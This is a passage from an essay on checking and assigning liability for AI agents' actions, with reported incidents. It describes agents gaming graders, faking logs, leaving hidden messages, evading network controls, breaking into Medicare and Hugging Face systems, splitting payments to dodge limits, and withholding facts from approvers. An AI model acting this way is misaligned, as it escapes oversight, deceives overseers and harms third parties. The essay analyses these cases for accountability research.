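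The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The rule had applied to Knight for over a year by then, and the firm had assessed itself as compliant. Its assessment had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and did not cover what would happen if the order software itself malfunctioned.

Stock exchange orders are easier to check than most actions by AI agents. An exchange accepts orders only through its members, so a broker is always accountable for them, and each order consists of a few standard fields. An email or a contract can't be reduced to a price and a quantity, and an agent may have many ways to send it. The exchange precedent therefore applies best to purchases and payments.

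### A permitted step for an unwanted purpose

An action can pass every check even though the principal didn't want it. Kaul and colleagues give the example of an agent authorized to issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below that amount may still need a manager's agreement, or fall in a period when the owner has suspended refunds. A checking program can apply these restrictions once somebody has written them down, but owners don't foresee all the restrictions they will want.

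The Computer Weekly opinion article *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract* describes an agent assigned to reconcile a company's accounts. It finds a discrepancy and looks through the profiles of wealthy customers for an explanation. The agent has valid access, so the log contains only permitted requests. Capabilities wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent is using its own authority for something nobody intended rather than confusing two people's authority.

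The article's solution is to tie permission to a purpose. The company registers the agent's goal in advance, each request includes its purpose, and the software grants access only if the two match. For example, an agent could open the finance ledger only for reconciliation.

The purpose is hard to establish. An agent that opens the wealthy customers' profiles could label the request "reconciliation", and in a sense the label would be accurate. A registered purpose is more useful if somebody turns it into narrower permissions before the work begins. If the agent could open only the ledger and the table of discrepancies, an ordinary access check would refuse the request for the profiles, whatever its label.

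Software might be able to write these narrower permissions. Tallam describes PAuth, a system that works out from the user's written task which actions the agent should need and where the values in those actions should come from. If the task is to pay a plumber's invoice, the amount would have to come from that invoice. PAuth reportedly completed every harmless task in its tests and gave a warning in every attack, so the tests may have been too easy to reveal its limits. It might do worse on tasks that require steps the user couldn't have predicted, and those tasks are often why people use an agent.

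Sending a doubtful action to a person helps only if that person has the relevant facts. In Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an agent asks a manager to approve a supplier. It mentions the low price, fast delivery and existing relationship but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit, so the manager reasonably approves. The housing office could reduce this risk by showing the manager the office's own file on the supplier alongside the agent's summary.

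### Two hundred purchases of £499

Under the housing office's policy, an agent can spend up to £500 on refundable goods without asking anyone. If 200 agents each spend £499, every order passes the check, but together they spend £99,800. The agents don't have to coordinate for this to happen. Different employees might have started them for different repairs, or one agent might have divided a large job among 200 sub-agents.

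The problem isn't visible in any individual order. If 200 households each had an agent that spent £499 on boiler parts, the list of purchases could look identical, and nobody would object. The only difference in this case is that the housing office is paying for all of them. Noticing this requires knowing that the 200 agents have the same principal, so a check on actions needs thin identity whenever the total matters.

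Forrester describes smaller versions of the same problem. An agent with a $1,000 limit per transaction makes a $5,000 payment as five $1,000 transfers. Five agents, each limited to one message per customer per day, send the same customer five messages in one day.

The obvious remedy is a cumulative limit, like the ones brokers have to set for each customer. The office could let its agents spend a combined £5,000 a day without approval. Ten orders of £499 come to £4,990, so an eleventh would need a person's approval, and the office could lose no more than £5,000 that day without anyone noticing.

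The total has to include orders that the program has approved but the supplier hasn't yet charged for. Otherwise, 200 agents that ask in the same second could all pass because the recorded total is still zero. Some of Knight's limits similarly failed to count outstanding orders. An office with several checking programs would also need them to share one total. The SEC's staff make the same point about brokers that use separate control systems for different exchanges.

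With a shared limit, one faulty agent could use up the day's allowance by nine in the morning and leave the others unable to buy an urgent part, so each agent probably also needs a smaller limit of its own. Even a limit of £5,000 a day permits more than £1.8 million of spending a year.

Forrester describes another solution, in which the software accepts only one payment per invoice, however many agents try to pay it. This would stop an agent from splitting a $5,000 invoice into five payments, and the software wouldn't need to identify the agents. But it wouldn't stop 200 agents from paying 200 separate invoices, or a supplier from issuing five small invoices instead of a large one.

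Spending is easy to total, but some harm comes from a combination of actions, such as reading private mail, opening web pages and sending messages. Under a history-based policy, what an agent may do depends on what it has already done. The policy could allow all three kinds of action but block outgoing messages once the agent has opened both private mail and an unfamiliar web page.

Tallam describes a system of this kind, PCAS, that tracks how earlier messages and results led to each action and applies fixed rules to that history. It raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models. This is better evidence than Oswal and Cadeddu or Kaul and colleagues provide, but it comes from the people who proposed the system.

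Somebody still has to foresee which combinations are dangerous. Tallam cites research in which agents with web search identified people from anonymised interviews through steps that each seemed harmless. There is no obvious total to limit here, and a rule against searching the web after reading an interview would also block ordinary research. In another study, tasks that looked harmless separately broke company policy when combined, with a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios.

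A history-based policy also covers only the actions that a single party can observe. If the housing office's 200 agents buy from 200 shops, each shop has a record of one £499 order. The office's bank has a record of all 200 if the agents pay from the same account, and an office that wants to control its own spending has good reason to set them up that way. A fraudster trying to evade somebody else's limit would use 200 accounts in different names, which is the Sybil problem again.

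## Who is liable for what an agent does

When the checks on an agent's actions fail, somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose the plumber who mends the housing office's boilers pays for an agent that reorders parts. One night, without being asked, it orders 300 made-to-measure radiators for £90,000. The supplier can't sell them to anyone else, and the plumber's business has only £20,000. The plumber is the agent's principal, the software company that sells her the service is its deployer, and another company developed the model.

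The supplier will probably first ask the plumber to pay. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that a principal can't escape a contract by saying they didn't know what their AI agent was doing. They cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. The plumber might still get out of the contract if the supplier knew the order was a mistake.

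If she has to pay, she will want the money back from the software company or the developer, but her subscription terms may limit what she can recover. If she doesn't have to pay, the supplier is left with the radiators and needs another legal ground to claim from someone else. In both cases, what the claimant has to prove depends on what the law compares an agent to.

### Equipment, dog, child or employee

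Fry's video suggested a child, a piece of equipment or a dog as analogies for an agent, and lawyers often add an employee. The table gives the usual liability rules for each in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, though details vary from place to place.

| The agent is like | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | Precautions the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equipment used carelessly** | The careless user or deployer | A lack of reasonable care, which caused the loss | The limits, tests and checks that a court would expect |
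| **Defective equipment** | The manufacturer, and often the seller | A defect, which caused the loss | Safer design, tests before release, clear warnings |
| **A dog** | The keeper | That the dog did it and, in some places, that the keeper knew it was dangerous | A lead, a muzzle, or not keeping the dog |
| **A child** | The parent, if careless | Poor supervision, which caused the loss | Watching more closely when the child has known bad habits |
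| **An employee** | The employer | That the employee did something wrong in the course of the job | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and employing fewer people |

Under negligence, the rule for careless use, a careful person pays nothing even if the agent still does harm. Suppose ruinous orders cost suppliers an average of £9 per job, and the plumber could halve that by spending £6 per job on checks. A court that weighs cost against benefit wouldn't blame her for skipping the checks, because £6 of checks would prevent only £4.50 of harm. If the agent earns her £5 per job, she will keep using it, even though the £9 of harm is greater than her gain. If the law treated her as the agent's employer, she would have to pay the £9, so she would stop.

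The standard of reasonable care for agents is still unsettled. An article in Solicitors Journal suggests that courts may ask what authority the agent had, which actions the software blocked rather than merely forbade, and whether a person could really have stepped in. A plumber who set a £500 limit with her bank would do much better on these questions than one who wrote "don't spend too much" in the agent's instructions.

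To show that the agent was defective, the plumber might have to identify a safer design the company could reasonably have used. She would need the agent's records and probably an expert, which could cost a large part of what she hopes to recover. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, in product cases and in negligence generally, and the radiators injured nobody and damaged no property. But if she wins, the company has a reason to correct the fault for every customer.

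In California and many other American states, a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Under an older rule, the victim has to prove that the keeper knew the dog was dangerous, which gives keepers a reason not to find out. If the older rule were applied to agents, it would also matter which agents count as the same one. If an agent built on the same model placed a ruinous order for a roofer last month, the plumber may have had some warning. But if the developer has since updated the model, she could argue that her agent was a different one.

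Parents don't generally have to pay for all the harm their children cause, but they may have to if they let a child who starts fires play with matches. This rule suits an agent that gets more freedom as it proves reliable, but it assumes that close supervision is possible. Nobody can closely supervise 200 agents at once, so a court could decide that starting so many was careless.

Employers are liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if they were not careless themselves. A plumber's agent that orders 300 radiators instead of three is still doing its job, though badly. The order would be harder to classify if the plumber had used the agent only to write invoices. Courts often excuse an employer when the employee was pursuing private business, but an agent has no private business.

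It is also unclear who the employer is. The plumber gives the agent its tasks, but the software company chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and can change both. An employer does much the same when hiring and training someone. If the software company counts as the employer, the cost falls on a business that can spread it across thousands of subscriptions and add a spending limit to all of them.

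### Judging agents that have no intentions

Treating the agent as an employee helps the supplier only if the agent did something that would count as wrong. Some wrongs require a particular state of mind. For example, a salesperson generally commits fraud by making a false statement while knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true. If software can't know or intend anything, a company could escape liability for fraud by replacing its sales staff with agents.

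Ayres and Balkin want to prevent this. They assume that AI agents, "at least the ones we currently have", don't have intentions in the way people do. But courts have long dealt with companies, which have no single mind, and with people whose thoughts nobody can read. Courts either presume that someone intended the consequences of their actions or measure their conduct against an objective standard such as reasonable care. For instance, a driver who runs somebody over is negligent, whatever they were thinking, if a reasonable driver would have braked.

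Ayres and Balkin find that when the law asks what a person actually thought, the best reason is usually to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats had some awareness that the messages were threatening. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear that a court would misread something innocent. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear, so this reason for a lenient standard doesn't apply to it.

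They conclude that where a person would be liable only if they acted with knowledge or purpose, the law should instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use an AI system. Where the law already holds people to a higher standard, as it does trustees, it should hold them to that same standard when they use AI. Nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a person.

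If someone asks a chatbot to list a man's crimes and it invents several, Ayres and Balkin would compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and ask whether its designers had taken reasonable steps, such as testing and filtering. They wouldn't compare it to a careless journalist, who should have checked the facts, because a language model doesn't work the way a journalist does. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, and each would have a duty that matches its role. A user who publishes the invented crimes without checking them could be liable too.

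This approach can leave victims worse off than if a person had done the same thing. Suppose the plumber's agent persuades the supplier to start work by falsely claiming that the housing office has guaranteed the order. If a human assistant had told that lie while doing the job, the plumber would probably have to pay, even if she had chosen the assistant carefully. But if liability depends on whether people designed and used the agent with reasonable care, and they did, the supplier gets nothing. That conflicts with the principle that using an agent shouldn't lower anyone's duty.

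Ayres and Balkin could reply that the court should presume the agent intended to deceive, since they also recommend ascribing intentions to AI where necessary. But they give little guidance on when a court should presume intention and when it should ask about reasonable care, and in this case who pays depends on that choice.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts use a set of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It cites experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates whether an AI system is a legal person from how the law assigns intent and responsibility. A court could then treat an agent's calculated lie differently from a mistake without making the agent a legal person. The drawback is that both sides would have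 to argue over the agent's behaviour in detail, which is much of the work an objective standard avoids.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian small-claims case shows that a tribunal may need to decide little about the nature of AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, passenger Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt to apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt booked flights for $1,630.36, applied within days, and didn't get the reduced fare.

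Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that:

1. Air Canada owed a duty of care.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. Air Canada made it negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. This caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

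The rule in this case attaches to the deployer. The tribunal did not ask who had developed the chatbot or examine how Air Canada had tested it, and Air Canada gave no information about how it worked. The tribunal found a lack of reasonable care largely because the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. In practice, that is close to making a company pay for any wrong answer that a customer reasonably believes.

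The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives bad advice is a simpler case than an agent that acts. Moffatt had dealt directly with Air Canada and relied on its chatbot's advice. If the plumber's agent had accidentally cancelled a stranger's order, the stranger would not have relied on anything the plumber or the agent said, and might struggle to show that the plumber owed them any duty.

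### Blaming the AI in California

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend themselves by claiming that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition narrow.

AB 316 is narrow because it removes an excuse without creating a new right to compensation. The supplier would still have to prove its case against the plumber, the software company or the developer. Each could still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the order, or show that somebody else was more at fault. The law applies to developers, deployers and users alike and doesn't determine which of them is liable.

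A developer that can't argue that the AI acted by itself will argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and personal injuries, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability merely because the particular chain of events was new or obscure. On a similar view of financial loss, the supplier would only have to show that an agent with access to money might foreseeably spend too much of it, not that anyone could have predicted an order for 300 radiators. The more generally a court describes the harm, the easier it is to call it foreseeable.

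### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises rules on defective products from 1985. It explicitly covers software, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

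The directive places liability first on the manufacturer. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as one, so the plumber's software company would probably be the agent's manufacturer, and the model's developer would probably be the manufacturer of a component. Both could then be liable for the whole loss, and neither could limit its liability to an injured person by contract. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. The directive therefore places liability mainly on developers and on deployers that sell agents, not on people who only use them.

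The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

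Even so, the directive wouldn't help with the radiators. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. Someone could have a claim if an agent deleted their family's photographs, or switched off their heating in winter so that the pipes burst. The plumber and supplier would have to rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place for other kinds of claim.

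One defence for manufacturers is that scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. Developers of unpredictable agents will probably use this defence often. But they can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after release if it came from their own software update or from a missing safety update. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

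The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. According to the legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026), older products remain under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Since developers update agents frequently, companies and claimants may often disagree about which rules apply.

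### Traffic notices for cars without a driver

Driverless cars are a simpler test of who should be liable for a machine's acts, because the traffic rules they must follow already exist. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. From July 2026, AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer.

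The traffic rule attaches to the act, but the notice goes to the company. In the terms used for AI agents, a company such as Waymo is both developer and deployer. The notice alerts the state's motor vehicle department rather than imposing an ordinary driver's fine. The department can restrict or suspend a company's permit to run driverless cars. A company with thousands of cars might treat occasional fines as a business expense, but a suspension could stop the whole fleet.

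The same arrangement would be difficult to apply to most AI agents. A driverless car has a number plate, the company running it can lose its permit, and its traffic offences happen in public. Many agents have no public identifier and no company whose permit is at stake, and they act out of public view.

### The agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Accountability can be hard to settle even when everyone knows which company ran the agent. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was testing internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. The agent had been researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public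 data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. In it, OpenAI said that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia rated the impact as low. It took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach four days later.

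At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. By then the company was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its own records for similar incidents. So the link between the agent and the company existed mainly in OpenAI's own files, and Australia knew of it only because OpenAI chose to report it.

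OpenAI was the agent's developer, deployer and principal, so the dispute was about whether anyone had committed an offence rather than which party was responsible. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) indicates that some experts wanted a prosecution. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police later told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no current law.

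The government hasn't published the findings of its review, so its legal reasoning is unclear. Intention is a likely obstacle, since Australia's main offence of unauthorised access requires a person who means to gain access and knows that they don't have permission. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing until August, such a person would be hard to find. Ayres and Balkin describe this gap. A civil claim wouldn't require proof of intention, but the agency could claim for little beyond the time its staff spent on the breach.

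On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator can impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The details could still change, because the review recommended only that the government "consider" making reporting mandatory, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

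The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Britain already has one for bribery. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this, even if its directors knew nothing. A similar offence for AI would make liability depend on the company's precautions rather than on anyone's intent. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know "the computer was loaded".

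However, harsher penalties could encourage companies to hide breaches. A company that discovers a breach nobody else would have found has a reason to stay silent if reporting it leads to prosecution. The Australian plan is therefore likely to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

### When a contractor runs the test

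Meta blamed a contractor, Irregular, for breaches that happened during tests. The dispute is about how to divide responsibility between two known companies, an AI developer and a security-testing firm.

In common-law countries, a company is usually liable for an employee's carelessness but not for an independent contractor's. But it can be liable for its own mistakes, such as choosing an incompetent contractor or giving bad instructions, and for some especially dangerous work. A victim would therefore want to know who set up the test environment, who could have stopped the agent, and who decided that it was safe to run. The two companies have this information, and each has a reason to emphasise the other's mistakes.

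AB 316 wouldn't settle such a dispute. It would stop both companies from blaming the AI, but it expressly lets a defendant present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The EU directive is stricter, because a manufacturer owes the victim the full amount even if a third party's act contributed to the damage. The victim doesn't have to wait while the companies argue, and the manufacturer can try to recover a share from others who are liable. But a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves it never put the product on the market or into service, which might exempt the maker of a model still in testing.

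A contract can settle in advance which company pays, but it can't take away an outsider's claim. Such a contract works best when it assigns the cost to whoever controls the risk. For example, if Irregular controlled the test network, it could have checked that the network was closed, while Meta would have known more about what the model might try.

### Insurance and people who can't pay

Liability also depends on the responsible party having enough money to pay. If the plumber owes £90,000 and has £20,000, the supplier loses at least £70,000. The plumber also has less reason to be careful. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 each year that her agent places the order. The expected harm is £90 a year, but she can lose only £20,000, so her own expected loss is £20 a year. She wouldn't spend £50 a year on a check that prevented the order, even though it would avoid £90 a year in expected harm.

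Compulsory insurance, which most countries require for cars, deals with both problems. The insurer pays the supplier in full, and the plumber pays a premium of at least £90 a year on average to cover her risk. If the insurer charges her £80 less for installing the £50 check, she has a reason to buy it. If it charges every customer the same, insurance makes her less careful, because she no longer risks even her £20,000. Insurers therefore need to know which precautions work, and could require a spending limit just as they require locks on doors.

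Car insurers can set prices because they have records of millions of accidents and one driver's crash seldom causes another's. But Solicitors Journal warns that agents with the same model and context may fail in the same way and cause thousands of losses before anyone reports the first. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 plumbers, each with a one-in-1,000 risk each year of a £90,000 order. If the orders are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or £900,000. If they all come from one faulty update, it pays nothing in most years but faces £900 million of claims in one year out of 1,000. The average is the same, but an insurer that had set aside only enough for an ordinary year would go bankrupt.

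Insurers could respond by capping what they pay for any one fault, which would leave some victims with nothing when the fault was widespread. They could also insure developers instead of users. The developer, who can correct the fault, would then pay the premium for a single policy on the model, though the insurer would still need enough money to cover a year of unusually high claims.

Insurance doesn't help if nobody can find the person who should have had it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that the law has recognised nonhuman legal persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and modern companies. They all acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person in that role. Rajagopalan concludes that making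 the agent a legal person is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement.

Compensation funds can pay victims in such cases. In Britain, motor insurers jointly finance a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. The EU directive allows member states to use compensation schemes when nobody is liable under its rules or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. Developers or insurers could finance a similar fund for harm from untraceable agents. Careful companies would then pay for harm caused by people who had avoided both identification and insurance, but the steel supplier would recover at least some of its loss.

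## Who answers when many agents cause harm together

The supplier left with 300 radiators has one agent to complain about and three parties who might pay. If hundreds of agents had caused the loss together, deciding who should pay could be much harder, even if every agent's owner were on record.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Suppose a housing office demolishes the wrong building because a surveyor misread a plan, a clerk copied the mistake and a manager signed the order without reading it. All three were careless, but each can point out that the others could have prevented the demolition.

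People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could control the machine and had some idea of what it would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when machines keep learning, there may be nobody who meets those conditions.

Better records help with the problem of many hands, because investigators can use them to find who was at fault and divide the responsibility. In a responsibility gap, an investigator could learn everything that everyone did and still find nobody at fault, so the law has to either leave the loss with the victim or make somebody pay without being at fault.

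### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers store and share AI models, data and code. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking exercise. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

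Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Each agent's instructions limited it to one particular flaw in a practice target. But an estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They had already worked out the answers but believed that a grader would check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as the investigators could tell, there was no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in those answers.

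Wijk and colleagues could attribute much of what happened to particular agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, and from a sample of 100 messages they concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board. They identified the agent that started the board, the one that found working Hugging Face credentials, and a coordinator that gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with this coordinator. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

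The records have weaknesses, however. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the log to show a different command from the one they ran, though every fake the investigators found was a small test. Any agent could post under any name, and one admitted accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. But a signature proved only that a message came from whoever had published the key, and one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking it.

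The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model.

They could attribute much less to people. The questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards, its own investigation or how the behaviour arose in training. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that they did not determine when OpenAI became aware of what the agents were doing. METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models involved and examine training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

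OpenAI's technical report, also from August, gives some of the missing dates. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store, and the company shut it down. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July.

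### Many hands inside one company

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues that people can be responsible for known kinds of failure in an AI system even if they can't predict its every output, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*. His argument is a reason to doubt that the attack on Hugging Face left a responsibility gap, even though nobody at OpenAI chose to carry it out. Hilbert would trace a harm through five layers of human choice: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and care after deployment.

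Decisions in nearly every layer at OpenAI were open to question. The agents' objective was to score well on tasks that were often impossible. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It ran the tests without the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and gave many agents access to the same software store. The instructions seem to have been sound. But staff had several warnings before the attack, and by 5 July they knew that agents in these tests would break into systems to get what they needed, even if nobody could have predicted the next target.

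This is much closer to the problem of many hands than to a responsibility gap. One team knew something in May, the on-call staff knew more in June, and the leaders who could have stopped the tests knew too little. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they had caused, known and chosen. He thought it a mistake to blame whoever is at the top for everything, or to blame an organisation as a whole and nobody in particular. OpenAI identifies staff only by their roles in its account of these decisions, so outsiders can't yet judge each person by Thompson's criteria.

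Official inquiries have concentrated on OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, August 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions (Reuters, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). At a hearing that month, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers, but the senators didn't agree on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The Federal Trade Commission has also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

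California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a court to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also seeks $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The total would depend heavily on whether the court counts one violation for the attack, one for each of the 700 agents or one for each customer OpenAI allegedly misled.

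Bonta rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details. No court has yet tested these claims.

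### What each kind of rule would have settled

The law forbids breaking into somebody's servers, whoever does it, so a rule attached to the action is enough to establish that the agents did something they shouldn't have. Hugging Face could also defend itself without knowing the actor, and it locked the agents out on 13 July, a week before anyone knew whose they were.

A rule on individual acts would have worked less well against the messages that made the attack possible. In May, agents had left one another notes using a login that OpenAI had given them for fetching software. Like the £499 purchases, each note was harmless by itself. OpenAI could have blocked agents from leaving notes, but only by anticipating every way they might do it. Replacing the store on 6 July erased the old messages, but within two days agents had found another way to leave new ones.

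Hugging Face would have known whom to call if the agents had carried a thin identity. The company announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation. The companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same incident.

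An ID would have shortened those days of confusion only if the agents couldn't act without it. They were using other people's credentials and other companies' services. A deployer could have its network label all outgoing traffic instead of relying on agents to identify themselves, but these agents had also got around the network's controls.

Attribution can take much longer when the company running the agents doesn't come forward. In May 2026, somebody attacked RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names and the code looked machine-written. In November the law firm wrote that OpenAI was still investigating.

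Anyone applying thick identity would have to decide whether to count the attackers of Hugging Face as 700 agents or one. The shared-goals test that Arbel and colleagues propose gives some support for counting them as one, because agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing in order to help the others. But they also ignored one another's requests to wait, and some volunteered only because they thought they had already failed. One refused to join the attack, according to a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

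The answer would have made little practical difference, because OpenAI ran all the agents and could stop them all. It ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July. But even a whole model was too small a unit, because on 19 July agents built on a different internal model had used material the earlier agents left behind to regain administrator access to the software store.

### Seven hundred principals

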